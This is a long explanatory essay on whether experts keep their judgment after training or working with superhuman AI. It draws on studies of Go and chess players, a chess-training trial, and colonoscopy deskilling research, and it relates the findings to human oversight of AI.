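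DeepMind published AlphaGo's method but not the program. Other programmers built similar engines, and in 2017 they released free ones stronger than any professional. Players now study heavily with these engines, but tournament rules forbid consulting them during a game, so tournament moves still show unaided skill.

### Scoring seventy years of moves

An engine suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. A player can also try a move of her own and see how it would affect her chance of winning. The engine gives no reasons, so she has to work out for herself why one move is better than another. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player whose published remarks Choi and colleagues quote, also uses an engine to predict how opponents will open. He said engines had made it almost meaningless for players to review their games together, as they used to.

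Engines also let researchers grade games from long before engines existed. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used an engine called KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They gave each move a score, the decision quality index:

score = 100 − (win chance after the engine's best move − win chance after the move played)

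If the engine's best move would give a player a 54% chance of winning and she plays a move that gives her 51%, her score is 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. A player who plays the engine's best move scores 100 even when she is losing, so the index measures the quality of her choice regardless of her position.

By this measure, professionals hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, and then their scores rose sharply. The long flat stretch surprised Shin and colleagues. Professionals played for a living and could study every famous game of the past, but perhaps they were learning mostly from others who shared their mistakes. That would support the view that good feedback can improve even an expert's judgment. However, Shin and colleagues scored only the first 60 moves of each game, and professional games usually last more than 200.

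The timing alone doesn't prove that engines caused the rise. Players doing military service in South Korea have little time or equipment to study with an engine. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared them with other Korean professionals, using 1.3 million moves from 2014 to 2020. The players with access to engines began to choose better moves after late 2017, but those in the military did not. An earlier version, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), put the difference at about 0.28 percentage points of win chance per move. It also found that players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, had not fallen reliably behind the others, so military life probably doesn't explain the difference. However, players in service could enter at most about one tournament a month, so there are few games to judge them by.

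AlphaGo's moves alone seem to have taught professionals little. They could study its games against Lee from March 2016, but Shin, Kim and Kim found a clear improvement only after October 2017, when the free engine Leela Zero let players see alternative moves, their estimated win chances and the likely continuations. A rater who sees two finished chatbot answers without scores gets about as much information as a player who had only AlphaGo's moves. However, by late 2017 players had also had more time to absorb the new ideas, so the extra information may not explain all of the improvement.

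Choi and colleagues date the change slightly earlier, to February 2017, when an update made the engine Leela stronger than any human. They examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best move. Afterwards, the gap was 0.76 points (about 30%) smaller on average, and players chose the engine's best move more often.

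Comparisons between groups also point to engines as the cause of the improvement. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and players from China and South Korea improved more than those from Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. An older program, weaker than the professionals, had made no measurable difference to their play. The improvement evidently came from a stronger player's feedback rather than just from having a practice partner that never got tired.

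Mistakes also became rarer and smaller. Moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points became 33.7% less common, and the largest drop in a game, which Choi and colleagues call the critical mistake, shrank by 21.9%. But these are percentage changes in small quantities. In the first 30 moves, a professional made a ten-point error about once in eight games, and the largest drop averaged less than six points. Shin Jin-seo's example of a critical mistake, a fall from 80% to 20%, was about ten times as large as that average.

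### Memory or understanding

A player can score well by memorising the moves an engine recommends without understanding the reasons for them. If professionals have learned only that, their improvement gives little reason for optimism about oversight, because an overseer needs to judge proposals she hasn't seen before. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for improvement where memorised engine moves should not help.

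Shin and colleagues first set aside every move that matched the engine's top choice. The remaining moves, about 60% of the total, had also improved, which memorising the engine's top choices would not explain. Players also replied better than before when an opponent departed from the engine's recommended sequence, a situation in which having memorised only that sequence would not have helped them.

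Shin and colleagues divided the first 60 moves into blocks of ten and found better play in moves 1 to 20 and also in moves 21 to 50. They did not report a gain for moves 51 to 60. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the database contained, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next.

Players also began playing new moves earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. That move should come later as the database grows, but after 2016 it started to come earlier. Players might have copied these novelties from engines at home, so Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis using only new moves that differed from the engine's top choice. They also ran a separate check in which they added 600,000 moves from games an engine had played against itself, dated as though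 they came before 2016. The rise in novelty appeared in both checks.

The first new move of a game also improved more than other moves. The table shows average scores compared with ordinary moves before 2016, based on estimates by Shin and colleagues.

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Players used to lose 0.61 points when they played a new move and now lose about 0.1, so new moves are nearly as good as others, but not better. The figures don't establish that inventiveness made people play better, as the paper's title suggests it can. Players may simply have learned which new moves were safe.

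In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player, argues that none of the tests of memorisation are convincing because they treat Go too much like chess, in which the whole board matters from the start. Go players begin in the corners with *joseki*, standard sequences that they learn by heart. Moves in one corner have little effect on the others at first, so a new board position can consist entirely of familiar corners. In one of her practice games, the position at move 7 was already absent from a database of 80,000 games. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for each part of the board.

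Arithmetic supports her. If players knew only 20 sequences for each corner, they could combine them in 160,000 ways (20⁴), even without changing the order of play. The 600,000 engine moves amount to only 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, so most combinations of familiar corners would have counted as new.

Her argument also weakens the tests that rely on departures from the engine's top choice. Early in a game, she says, there are almost always more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and good players know roughly which ones the engine rates highly. Someone who plays the engine's third choice, or answers it, may be relying on memory as much as someone who plays its first.

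Professionals have adopted the engines' corner patterns. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in a corner. Before strong engines became public, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7% on its own.

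They also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the patterns' shares and is higher when a few patterns dominate. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, the same drop in variety as going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The best players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi, Kang and colleagues think stronger players better understand why the new patterns work and how to continue from them. But stronger players might also just prepare more thoroughly.

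Professionals replaced many old corner patterns with a few new ones, but they can still combine these into board positions that no database contains, so openings can become newer and less varied at the same time. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, cite research in which professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo's victory and then stabilised. This doesn't mean that the old variety came back, since players may have settled on the openings that engines rate highest.

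Convergence would be a concern in oversight because people who learn their standards from the same AI may all miss the same flaw. Even superhuman Go engines have flaws. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat a leading engine by slowly encircling a large group of its stones, a strategy researchers had found using another program. Professionals who study with engines learn a great deal about good moves but may not learn where the engines are wrong.

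The tests by Shin and colleagues therefore rule out only crude memorising, in which players repeat whole openings. Players could still have learned many small patterns, but they would have to decide which pattern suits the rest of the board. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that she makes up to ten real decisions before move 60 of a tournament game, and some of the improvement could come from decisions like these.

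### Play after move 60

Vazquez Nuñez also argues that professionals' play after move 60, when most games are decided, has not improved. She had expected at least a small improvement. If she is right, professionals have learned from engines to copy good openings but not to judge the complicated positions that follow.

Her evidence comes from the 2021 study by Shin, Kim and Kim, who compared professionals' moves with an engine's at each stage of the game. After free engines appeared, the gap between the two shrank for moves 1 to 50 but not for moves 51 to 140. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that later positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to learn general lessons from them.

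It is not entirely clear which moves these are. The paper refers to moves 1 to 50 "for each player", and a player's fiftieth move comes at about move 100 of the game. If the paper counts each player's moves separately throughout, professionals improved well beyond move 60. But one check in the 2020 version excludes moves numbered above 150, which removes about 27% of all moves. With separate counting, that cut-off would fall at about move 300 of the game, when nearly every game is over, so the check would exclude almost no moves.

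Counting both players' moves together fits much better, although the 2020 version counts one player's moves separately in another analysis. The 2023 paper, which shares two authors with the earlier work, also describes the learning as concentrated in the first 60 moves of the game. So Vazquez Nuñez is probably right about where the measured improvement ends.

The data from Choi and colleagues are consistent with her claim. Younger players improved more than older ones by an estimated 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180. If every game had lasted 180 moves, the difference would total 180 × 0.050 = 9.0 points, with 30 × 0.203 = 6.1 coming from the first 30 moves. The other 150 moves would contribute 2.9 points, or about 0.02 each. A difference of 0.1 per move between moves 31 and 60 would account for all 2.9 points, leaving no difference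 in later play. An improvement that younger and older players shared equally would not show up in this calculation.

Game results are harder to interpret. After engines became public, younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older players', and better opening moves accounted for about 19% of that rise. Better play later in the game might explain some of the rest, and so might age, since younger players were gaining experience while some older ones were probably past their best.

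A flat score after move 60 does not quite prove that skill stayed flat, because the same mistake reduces a player's chance of winning more in a close game than in a lopsided one. Vazquez Nuñez illustrates this with komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. On an empty board, her engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point changes the chance by 16 percentage points. A player whose chance has already fallen to 10% can lose at most another 10 percentage points.

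She considers this a minor problem when researchers compare moves from the same stage of the game. But if better openings now keep games close for longer, mistakes after move 60 will reduce a player's chance of winning more than equally bad mistakes did before 2016. Players could then have improved without the data showing it. Researchers could check for this by measuring mistakes in points of territory instead.

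The komi example also gives a scale for the opening gains. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so an improvement of 0.76 percentage points per move adds up to about 11 percentage points, less than the value of a single point of territory. One point can decide a close game, but it is a modest gain for players who have studied with superhuman AI for years.

Later positions may also have become harder. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the parts of a Go board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each area, then placed an extra stone at random and assigned strong links between areas whose predictions changed together. They summarised the links in one number, the largest eigenvalue of the resulting network, which is high when a single move can affect many fights at once.

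Professional games since 2016 have scored higher on this measure than those from 2000 to 2015, and now score nearly as high as Leela Zero's. Professionals who make as many mistakes as before, but in harder positions, may well have become better judges. However, the rise began in about 2008, long before engines overtook people. A high score also doesn't show skill by itself. Beginners' games score higher than masters' because beginners leave so many local fights unresolved.

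Cerioli and colleagues also found that people's errors in balanced positions still increase steadily through the late middle game, while tournament engines' errors stay rare. They conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions but still have trouble handling them. To find out whether today's professionals handle them better than their predecessors did, researchers would need to compare the two generations in equally complex positions.

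Professionals' use of time counts in favour of Vazquez Nuñez. Choi, Kang and colleagues found that players now spend less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare for with an engine. The extra thinking time should improve their later moves a little even if they have learned nothing about such positions from engines, but no improvement shows up.

There is good evidence that professionals choose better opening moves without help than they did before 2016, and that engines are the main reason. Nobody has shown a similar gain in later play, or a decline. In the 2021 study, the results for later moves from before engines became available overlapped with those from after. Years of study with an engine do not seem to have weakened professionals' unaided judgment at any stage of the game that researchers have measured.

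### How far Go resembles oversight

This is reassuring about people who use AI as professionals do, but many Go players use it differently. Vazquez Nuñez, who began teaching at an online Go school in 2020, estimates that about half of its students consulted an engine during at least one practice game and about one in ten did so habitually, although the games carried no prizes or ratings. Typically, a student got stuck on a difficult move and looked at the engine's move. Students who admitted this often felt they were still making their own decisions and improving, like the player in the earlier example who mistakes following a move for finding it.

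Vazquez Nuñez believes that people who consult an engine during a game usually end up playing its top suggestion every time. She says she has to resist the temptation to stop thinking whenever she studies with one herself. This is one teacher's testimony, based partly on her reading of students' games, and she did not test whether their unaided play got worse. Still, a student who glances at the engine's move and plays it acts much like an overseer who approves an agent's only proposal. The professional differs because she decides alone and consults the engine afterwards.

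Professionals also never stopped finding moves themselves. Every tournament game gives them hours of practice at doing so without help, and their income depends on how well they do it. Leading players earn over $100,000 a year in prize money. An engineer who now reviews code instead of writing it has lost most of the equivalent practice, and her employer may never test how well she reviews code without AI help. Studies of Go professionals therefore cannot show what happens to experts who stop producing their own work and only choose among AI-generated options.

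Nearly all of them had also learned to play before strong engines existed. Younger professionals gained the most from engines, which is encouraging, but even a 20-year-old in 2019 had done most of her training without one. It will take longer to find out how well people judge difficult positions when they have trained with an engine since their first lesson.

A clear score also makes a large difference. A game of Go ends with a winner, and engines learned to estimate win chances from the results of millions of games. Few overseers have a comparable measure. A contract may go untested for years, and five suggested research directions have no agreed ranking. A Go professional can nearly always trust the engine over her own judgment, but an overseer in such a field can't assume that an AI's scores for its own proposals are right.

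Some kinds of oversight could come closer to Go if overseers committed to a judgment and then found out how good it was. A programmer could write down what she thinks is wrong with a proposed change before running the tests, and a radiologist could record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion and later compare it with the biopsy result. They would still be judging work by other people or an AI, while the Go studies measured how well players produce their own moves.

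Researchers could use Go to test this more directly. They could show professionals three possible moves in an unfamiliar late-game position, with the engine's scores hidden, and ask which are sound. One group could then spend several months choosing among engine moves while another played and reviewed its own games. Both groups would then repeat the test with new positions. An engine could grade every answer, so the experiment would be far cheaper than a similar one with lawyers or doctors.

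## Chess since engines became stronger than people

Computers overtook the best chess players about twenty years before they overtook the best Go players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By the early 2000s, top players reported that they could no longer beat the strongest engines running on an ordinary PC (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*). Chess therefore offers a longer record than Go. Unlike Go, it has also had organised play in which people chose their moves with an engine's suggestions in front of them.

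### Centaur chess

Kasparov launched a format he called advanced chess in a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both players could consult a computer on any move. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The match with computers ended 3–3. Players later called a person and an engine working together a centaur.

In a centaur, a team of a person and a chess engine, the person has the final say on every move, much like an overseer choosing among proposals. Early engines calculated short sequences almost perfectly but often misjudged slow plans, so a person could help by steering the engine towards ideas it underrated. At a 2005 tournament, centaurs beat the strongest engines playing alone. Two American amateurs won, ahead of grandmasters with state-of-the-art computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to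 look very deeply into positions.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested whether those amateurs were an exception. The study followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments of three kinds. In ordinary tournaments players had no help, and in centaur tournaments they could consult an engine at any time. In engine tournaments the engine chose every move, and the player only selected the engine, adjusted its settings and supplied its database of openings.

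Krakowski and colleagues measured ordinary skill by Elo rating, which predicts results. A player rated R should average 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − R)/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, Regan (2024) puts a good club player at about 1,600, a master at 2,200 and a contender for the world title at 2,800.

| | Ordinary games | Centaur games | Engine games |
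|---|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each player's turns | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Change in the chance of winning with 183 more rating points | +22 percentage points | None detectable | None detectable |

A higher rating in ordinary chess helped people win ordinary games, but otherwise it only very slightly reduced their risk of losing a centaur game. This makes sense because the engines were much stronger than the players, with an average rating of 3,155 compared with just over 1,800. The two rating scales are only roughly comparable, but if they matched, an 1,800 player would score one point against such an engine in about 2,400 games, and a 2,000 player would score one in about 770. When either player disagrees with the engine, the engine is nearly always right, so the stronger player's extra knowledge hardly ever changes the result.

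Engine strength did not explain who won either, probably because anyone could download a good engine. But some people were consistently better at centaur chess. Players whose record in centaur tournaments was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win their next centaur game. Krakowski and colleagues found no link between this skill and ordinary chess skill. They traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and 10 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994.

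It is less clear what these people did so well. Players' forums and tournament reports mention choosing engines that would surprise an opponent and tuning them to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's engine. Krakowski and colleagues found no source that explained exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, perhaps because competitors keep their settings secret.

The strongest players also gradually stopped playing in centaur tournaments, where the average rating fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014. Ordinary chess skill still seemed useless when Krakowski and colleagues analyzed the years 2005 to 2008 separately, so the loss of skilled players probably doesn't explain that result.

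As engines improved, people had less to add. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), a history on a personal website, dates the period when a centaur (a person playing with an engine) could beat an engine playing alone from 1998 to about 2013. Chess knowledge stopped deciding centaur games while centaurs were still beating engines, because the remaining advantage came from managing the engines. An organisation could similarly see good results from its overseers for years without learning whether they still know the subject.

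The comparison is limited, however, because a chess engine is built to win, which is also what its user wants, so the user needs to catch only mistakes in play. An overseer may also have to check whether an AI has pursued the wrong goal, and that check is still needed when the AI is stronger.

### How well people play without help

Elo ratings can't show whether people play better than they used to, because they depend only on results against other people. If everyone improved equally, nobody's rating would change. Regan avoids this problem by estimating a rating from the moves themselves. An engine first scores every legal move in a position. His model gives the best move a probability p₁, and gives a move that is worse by an amount δ the probability

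p = p₁^k, where k = exp((δ/s)^c)

The parameter s stands for sensitivity, and a player with a smaller s distinguishes finer differences between moves. The parameter c stands for consistency in sharp positions. Suppose a position has only two reasonable moves, one better by a tenth of a pawn, and c is 1. A player with an s of 0.1 would choose the better move about two times in three, and a player with an s of 0.05 about four times in five. This leaves out a third parameter, which reflects how deeply a player thinks.

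Regan fits these parameters to a set of games and finds the Elo rating of players who typically play that way. The method is used mainly to catch cheats. The international federation, FIDE, uses it to flag players who match an engine's top choice far more often than their rating predicts (*Chess Signatures of Play*, 2026).

In 2011 Regan and Guy Haworth used an earlier version of this method on tournament games from several decades. They found that a given rating had corresponded to about the same quality of play since the 1970s. Far more people now hold very high ratings, so there are more excellent players than there were then, though that could be because more people take up chess seriously.

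*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared the moves of world champions and their opponents with an engine's choices. According to LMU Munich, Sunde's university, the dataset covers 24,000 games and 1.6 million moves played between 1890 and 2014. ChessBase's *Chess and scientific research* reports that players improved until about the age of 35 and then levelled off, and that later generations played better than earlier ones had at the same age.

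Players also began reaching a high level at a younger age. Strittmatter and colleagues link this shift to when players were born rather than to the year they played. If engines had made everyone better at once, the year of play should have mattered more. The link with birth year suggests that people gained from how they trained when young, and Strittmatter and colleagues name digital training material as a possible reason. But birth year and age together determine the year of play, so separating the effects of the three requires assumptions. Much of the overall rise also came before anyone owned a chess computer.

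Bilalić and colleagues concentrated on the computer age, analysing 11.6 million moves by elite players. Move quality rose fairly steadily over four decades among players of all ages. Only the youngest top players improved markedly faster in the late 1990s, when powerful PCs and the internet spread. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s made no significant difference to the best players' move quality, although Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that the neural-network program AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier analysis of 2.8 million moves by Bilalić and Vaci, had linked both periods to substantial improvements, but the larger dataset did not confirm this.

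Chess looks quite different from Go, where professionals' opening moves improved sharply within a few years of AlphaGo. The most likely reason is that Go players suddenly gained access to programs much stronger than themselves, whereas chess engines improved gradually. By the time neural networks arrived, elite chess players had already spent more than a decade studying with engines they could not beat.

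In 1958 Bobby Fischer became the youngest player to earn the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, at 15 years and 6 months. Nobody beat that record until 1991, but by 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months. Engines probably helped, but so did online opponents and huge collections of games, which arrived at about the same time.

### What else could explain better moves

Memorised openings are the most obvious problem. Before a tournament, players use engines to find strong opening moves and memorise them. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves per player, and a player loses an average of 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) on each move she works out herself. If she has memorised 10 perfect moves, her average loss over the game is 15 centipawns per move. If she memorises 20, it falls to 10. Her play seems to have improved by a third, although she judges new positions no better than before.

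Strittmatter and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out known opening moves, Nautilus reported. That is a good precaution but probably incomplete, since players also prepare new moves at home, which a list of known openings won't include.

Preparation with engines may also make people's openings more alike, as it did in Go. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studied Lichess, a website where players can ask an engine to review a finished game. It grouped players by how much engine feedback they had received, and the groups with more feedback played a narrower range of openings (a correlation of −0.59).

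The population of players has also changed. With more people playing, the best players should be stronger even if training has not improved, but the average can fall. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* reports that FIDE lowered the rating needed to enter its lists from 2,200 to 1,500, which brought in many weaker players. It also reports that fast-improving young players often have ratings below their true strength and take points from older opponents, who then appear to be declining.

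Modern games are faster, and people choose worse moves when they have less time. Until the 1990s, organisers also often adjourned long games overnight, and both sides analysed the position with helpers before resuming, so some moves in the older records were made with help. Players may therefore have improved more than the raw figures suggest, or less because of memorisation, and nobody has measured both effects in the same data.

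### Training against chess computers

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained almost unobtainable in the Soviet Union until 1989, which makes it easier to isolate their effect. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared players' progress in the two regions between 1970 and 2000. Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points, a small gain that would let a player score 51.6% instead of 50% against a previously equal opponent. The comparison includes players who never bought a computer, so the effect on users was probably larger.

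Several details suggest that training with computers caused the advantage. It appeared only in the years when one region had computers and the other did not, and only among players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. It was also larger in places with fewer chess events, where people had trouble finding human opponents. Early computers were more useful opponents when they played Black, and people's results seem to have improved more with White than with Black, though that difference could be due to chance.

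Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to computers were worse at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Their explanation is that computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired or distracted people make, so people who train against computers get less practice at exploiting them. Part of the effect may be statistical, since someone who already wins more often has less to gain from a blunder. But if the explanation is right, this finding matters more for oversight than the 11 points, because an overseer working with a good AI also sees few mistakes.

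### Two experiments on learning

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether the best chess players could learn something new from an engine. They searched AlphaZero's internal workings for concepts that human games did not seem to contain, and chose positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters first tried to solve one set of positions unaided, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts.

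All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than on the first set. This is encouraging because they could not have solved the new positions by memorising AlphaZero's moves. But each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and no comparison group solved both sets without studying AlphaZero's lines in between. The new positions may have been slightly easier, or the grandmasters may have got used to the kind of puzzle. The experiment also doesn't show whether they used the concepts in later games.

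Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a much larger trial with ordinary club players, which Poulidis described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Over 200 students trained for 12 weeks on a platform where they played against an engine set to their level. At important moments the platform alerted them that the position contained a best move, without revealing it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why. The researchers randomly gave half of the students a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the button was the only difference between the two groups.

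In tests without AI, students who had only the alerts had improved by 64%, and students who also had the button had improved by 30%. If both groups started at the same level, the button group finished about a fifth below the alerts-only group (1.30/1.64 = 0.79). The difference remained in tests some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

During training, by contrast, the button group played better at first because its members could look up the best move. The others caught up only towards the end, so a coach who judged by training games would have preferred the button.

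The button group also completed 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The remaining 19-point shortfall would then have to come from learning less per game. The losses came mainly from asking for help with problems that were hard but within the student's ability. Asking about very easy or impossibly hard positions did little harm.

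Students knew the button was bad for them but used it increasingly often, from about 5 requests a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Stronger players were no better at resisting it. The button reduced learning less for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but they too would have learned more without it. The trial is much firmer evidence than one Go teacher's observation that people who consult an engine during a game tend to stop thinking for themselves.

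Even so, the button group's judgment did not decline. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that both groups learned more than club members who did not use the platform. Those members were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. The trial shows that easy access to answers slows learning in people who are still improving, but not how it affects experts.

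### When engines improved players' judgment

The successes and the disappointments differ most clearly in whether people looked for a move before the engine showed them one. People who trained against chess computers and students who received only alerts had to choose every move themselves, and the grandmasters tried each position before they saw AlphaZero's answer. Students with the button could skip this search, and skipping it did the most harm on the problems that would have taught them most. The engine's advice was equally good in both groups of students, so its quality can't explain the gap. The engine still had to be good, because chess computers weaker than their owners rarely produced a reply that the owner had not foreseen.

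Most overseers resemble the students with the button, because they usually see the AI's proposal first. An alert that marked a risky part of a contract without identifying the problem would leave the reviewer more to work out. But the chess platform's alerts were always justified, and a reviewer who depended on less reliable alerts might stop reading the unmarked parts.

None of these studies tested people who regularly chose among several engine moves and then had to play alone. Centaur players regularly chose among engine moves, and many of them also played ordinary tournaments without an engine. Krakowski and colleagues collected their ratings from 2000 to 2017. A researcher could compare each player's ordinary results before and after taking up centaur chess with those of similar players who never did. Players whose ordinary results were already declining might be more likely to take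 up centaur chess, so the comparison would have to match players on recent form as well as rating. It would still be one of the few ways to see how years of choosing among an engine's suggestions affect someone who was already good.

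## How people perform once the AI's help is removed

Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, have already provided the kind of before-and-after comparison that centaur players could. Many were experts long before they had AI, and some have since worked both with and without it. During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth, and she decides whether it is one. She responds to alerts rather than choosing among proposals, but her results without the AI still depend on a kind of evaluative skill, because she has to tell growths from healthy tissue on her own.

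### Falling detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if they did get worse, they lost a skill they once had.

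The fall in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be anywhere from under 2 to over 10 percentage points. Critics pointed out that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later group, compared with 30% lower before the adjustment. Other differences could still matter, since the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

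The centres' work also changed in January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. This freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The endoscopists may not have been busier overall, because they had stopped doing the screening work. But the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, so it can't rule out that they hurried.

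Even with the AI switched on, endoscopists in the later period found an adenoma in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or something else, such as rushed procedures or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off.

Margondai and colleagues also object that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones declined significantly. The first point is weak, because the average number of adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as in the main result. The drop missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the number varies a lot from patient to patient. The second point is stronger, since endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. They may have been missing mainly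 small growths, which are harder to see and less dangerous.

The decline was also very uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing has changed, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could explain the large declines at the centres that started highest.

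Three months is a short time to forget years of practice, so a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less focused without it. They cite an experiment where people's eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI, and another where doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists with a reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do next. That could be sensible as long as the AI is on. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to this letter and other critics, described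 their study as hypothesis-generating.

### Colonoscopy in Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a repeat of the Polish study comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through more than 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

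| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI. They seemed to keep some of this gain afterwards, but what they kept disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced endoscopists hardly changed. Their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

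Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline might therefore fade once people work without AI all the time. The Norwegian average also covers everything each endoscopist did after the AI was removed, so an early dip could have occurred but not show up in it.

Two less reassuring explanations could also reconcile the studies. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a similar decline if the Polish endoscopists were missing mainly small polyps.

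Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the endoscopists alternated between working with and without it, as the Polish ones did. In 4,712 colonoscopies, their detection without AI did not decline, and those who were good at finding adenomas from the start improved. This is evidence that alternating is not enough to cause a decline.

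However, people can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some harm from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, welcomed the findings but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. Endoscopists also found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI (1.8% of patients, compared with 0.7% in rooms with AI). In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team attributed this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. This is reasonable, but it means the two groups were not as well matched as the design intended.

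If the Polish decline is real, many trials of medical AI may exaggerate how much it helps. These trials compare the same doctors' results with and without AI, so if doctors do worse than they used to when the AI is off, the benefit will look larger than it is.

### Programmers with a new library

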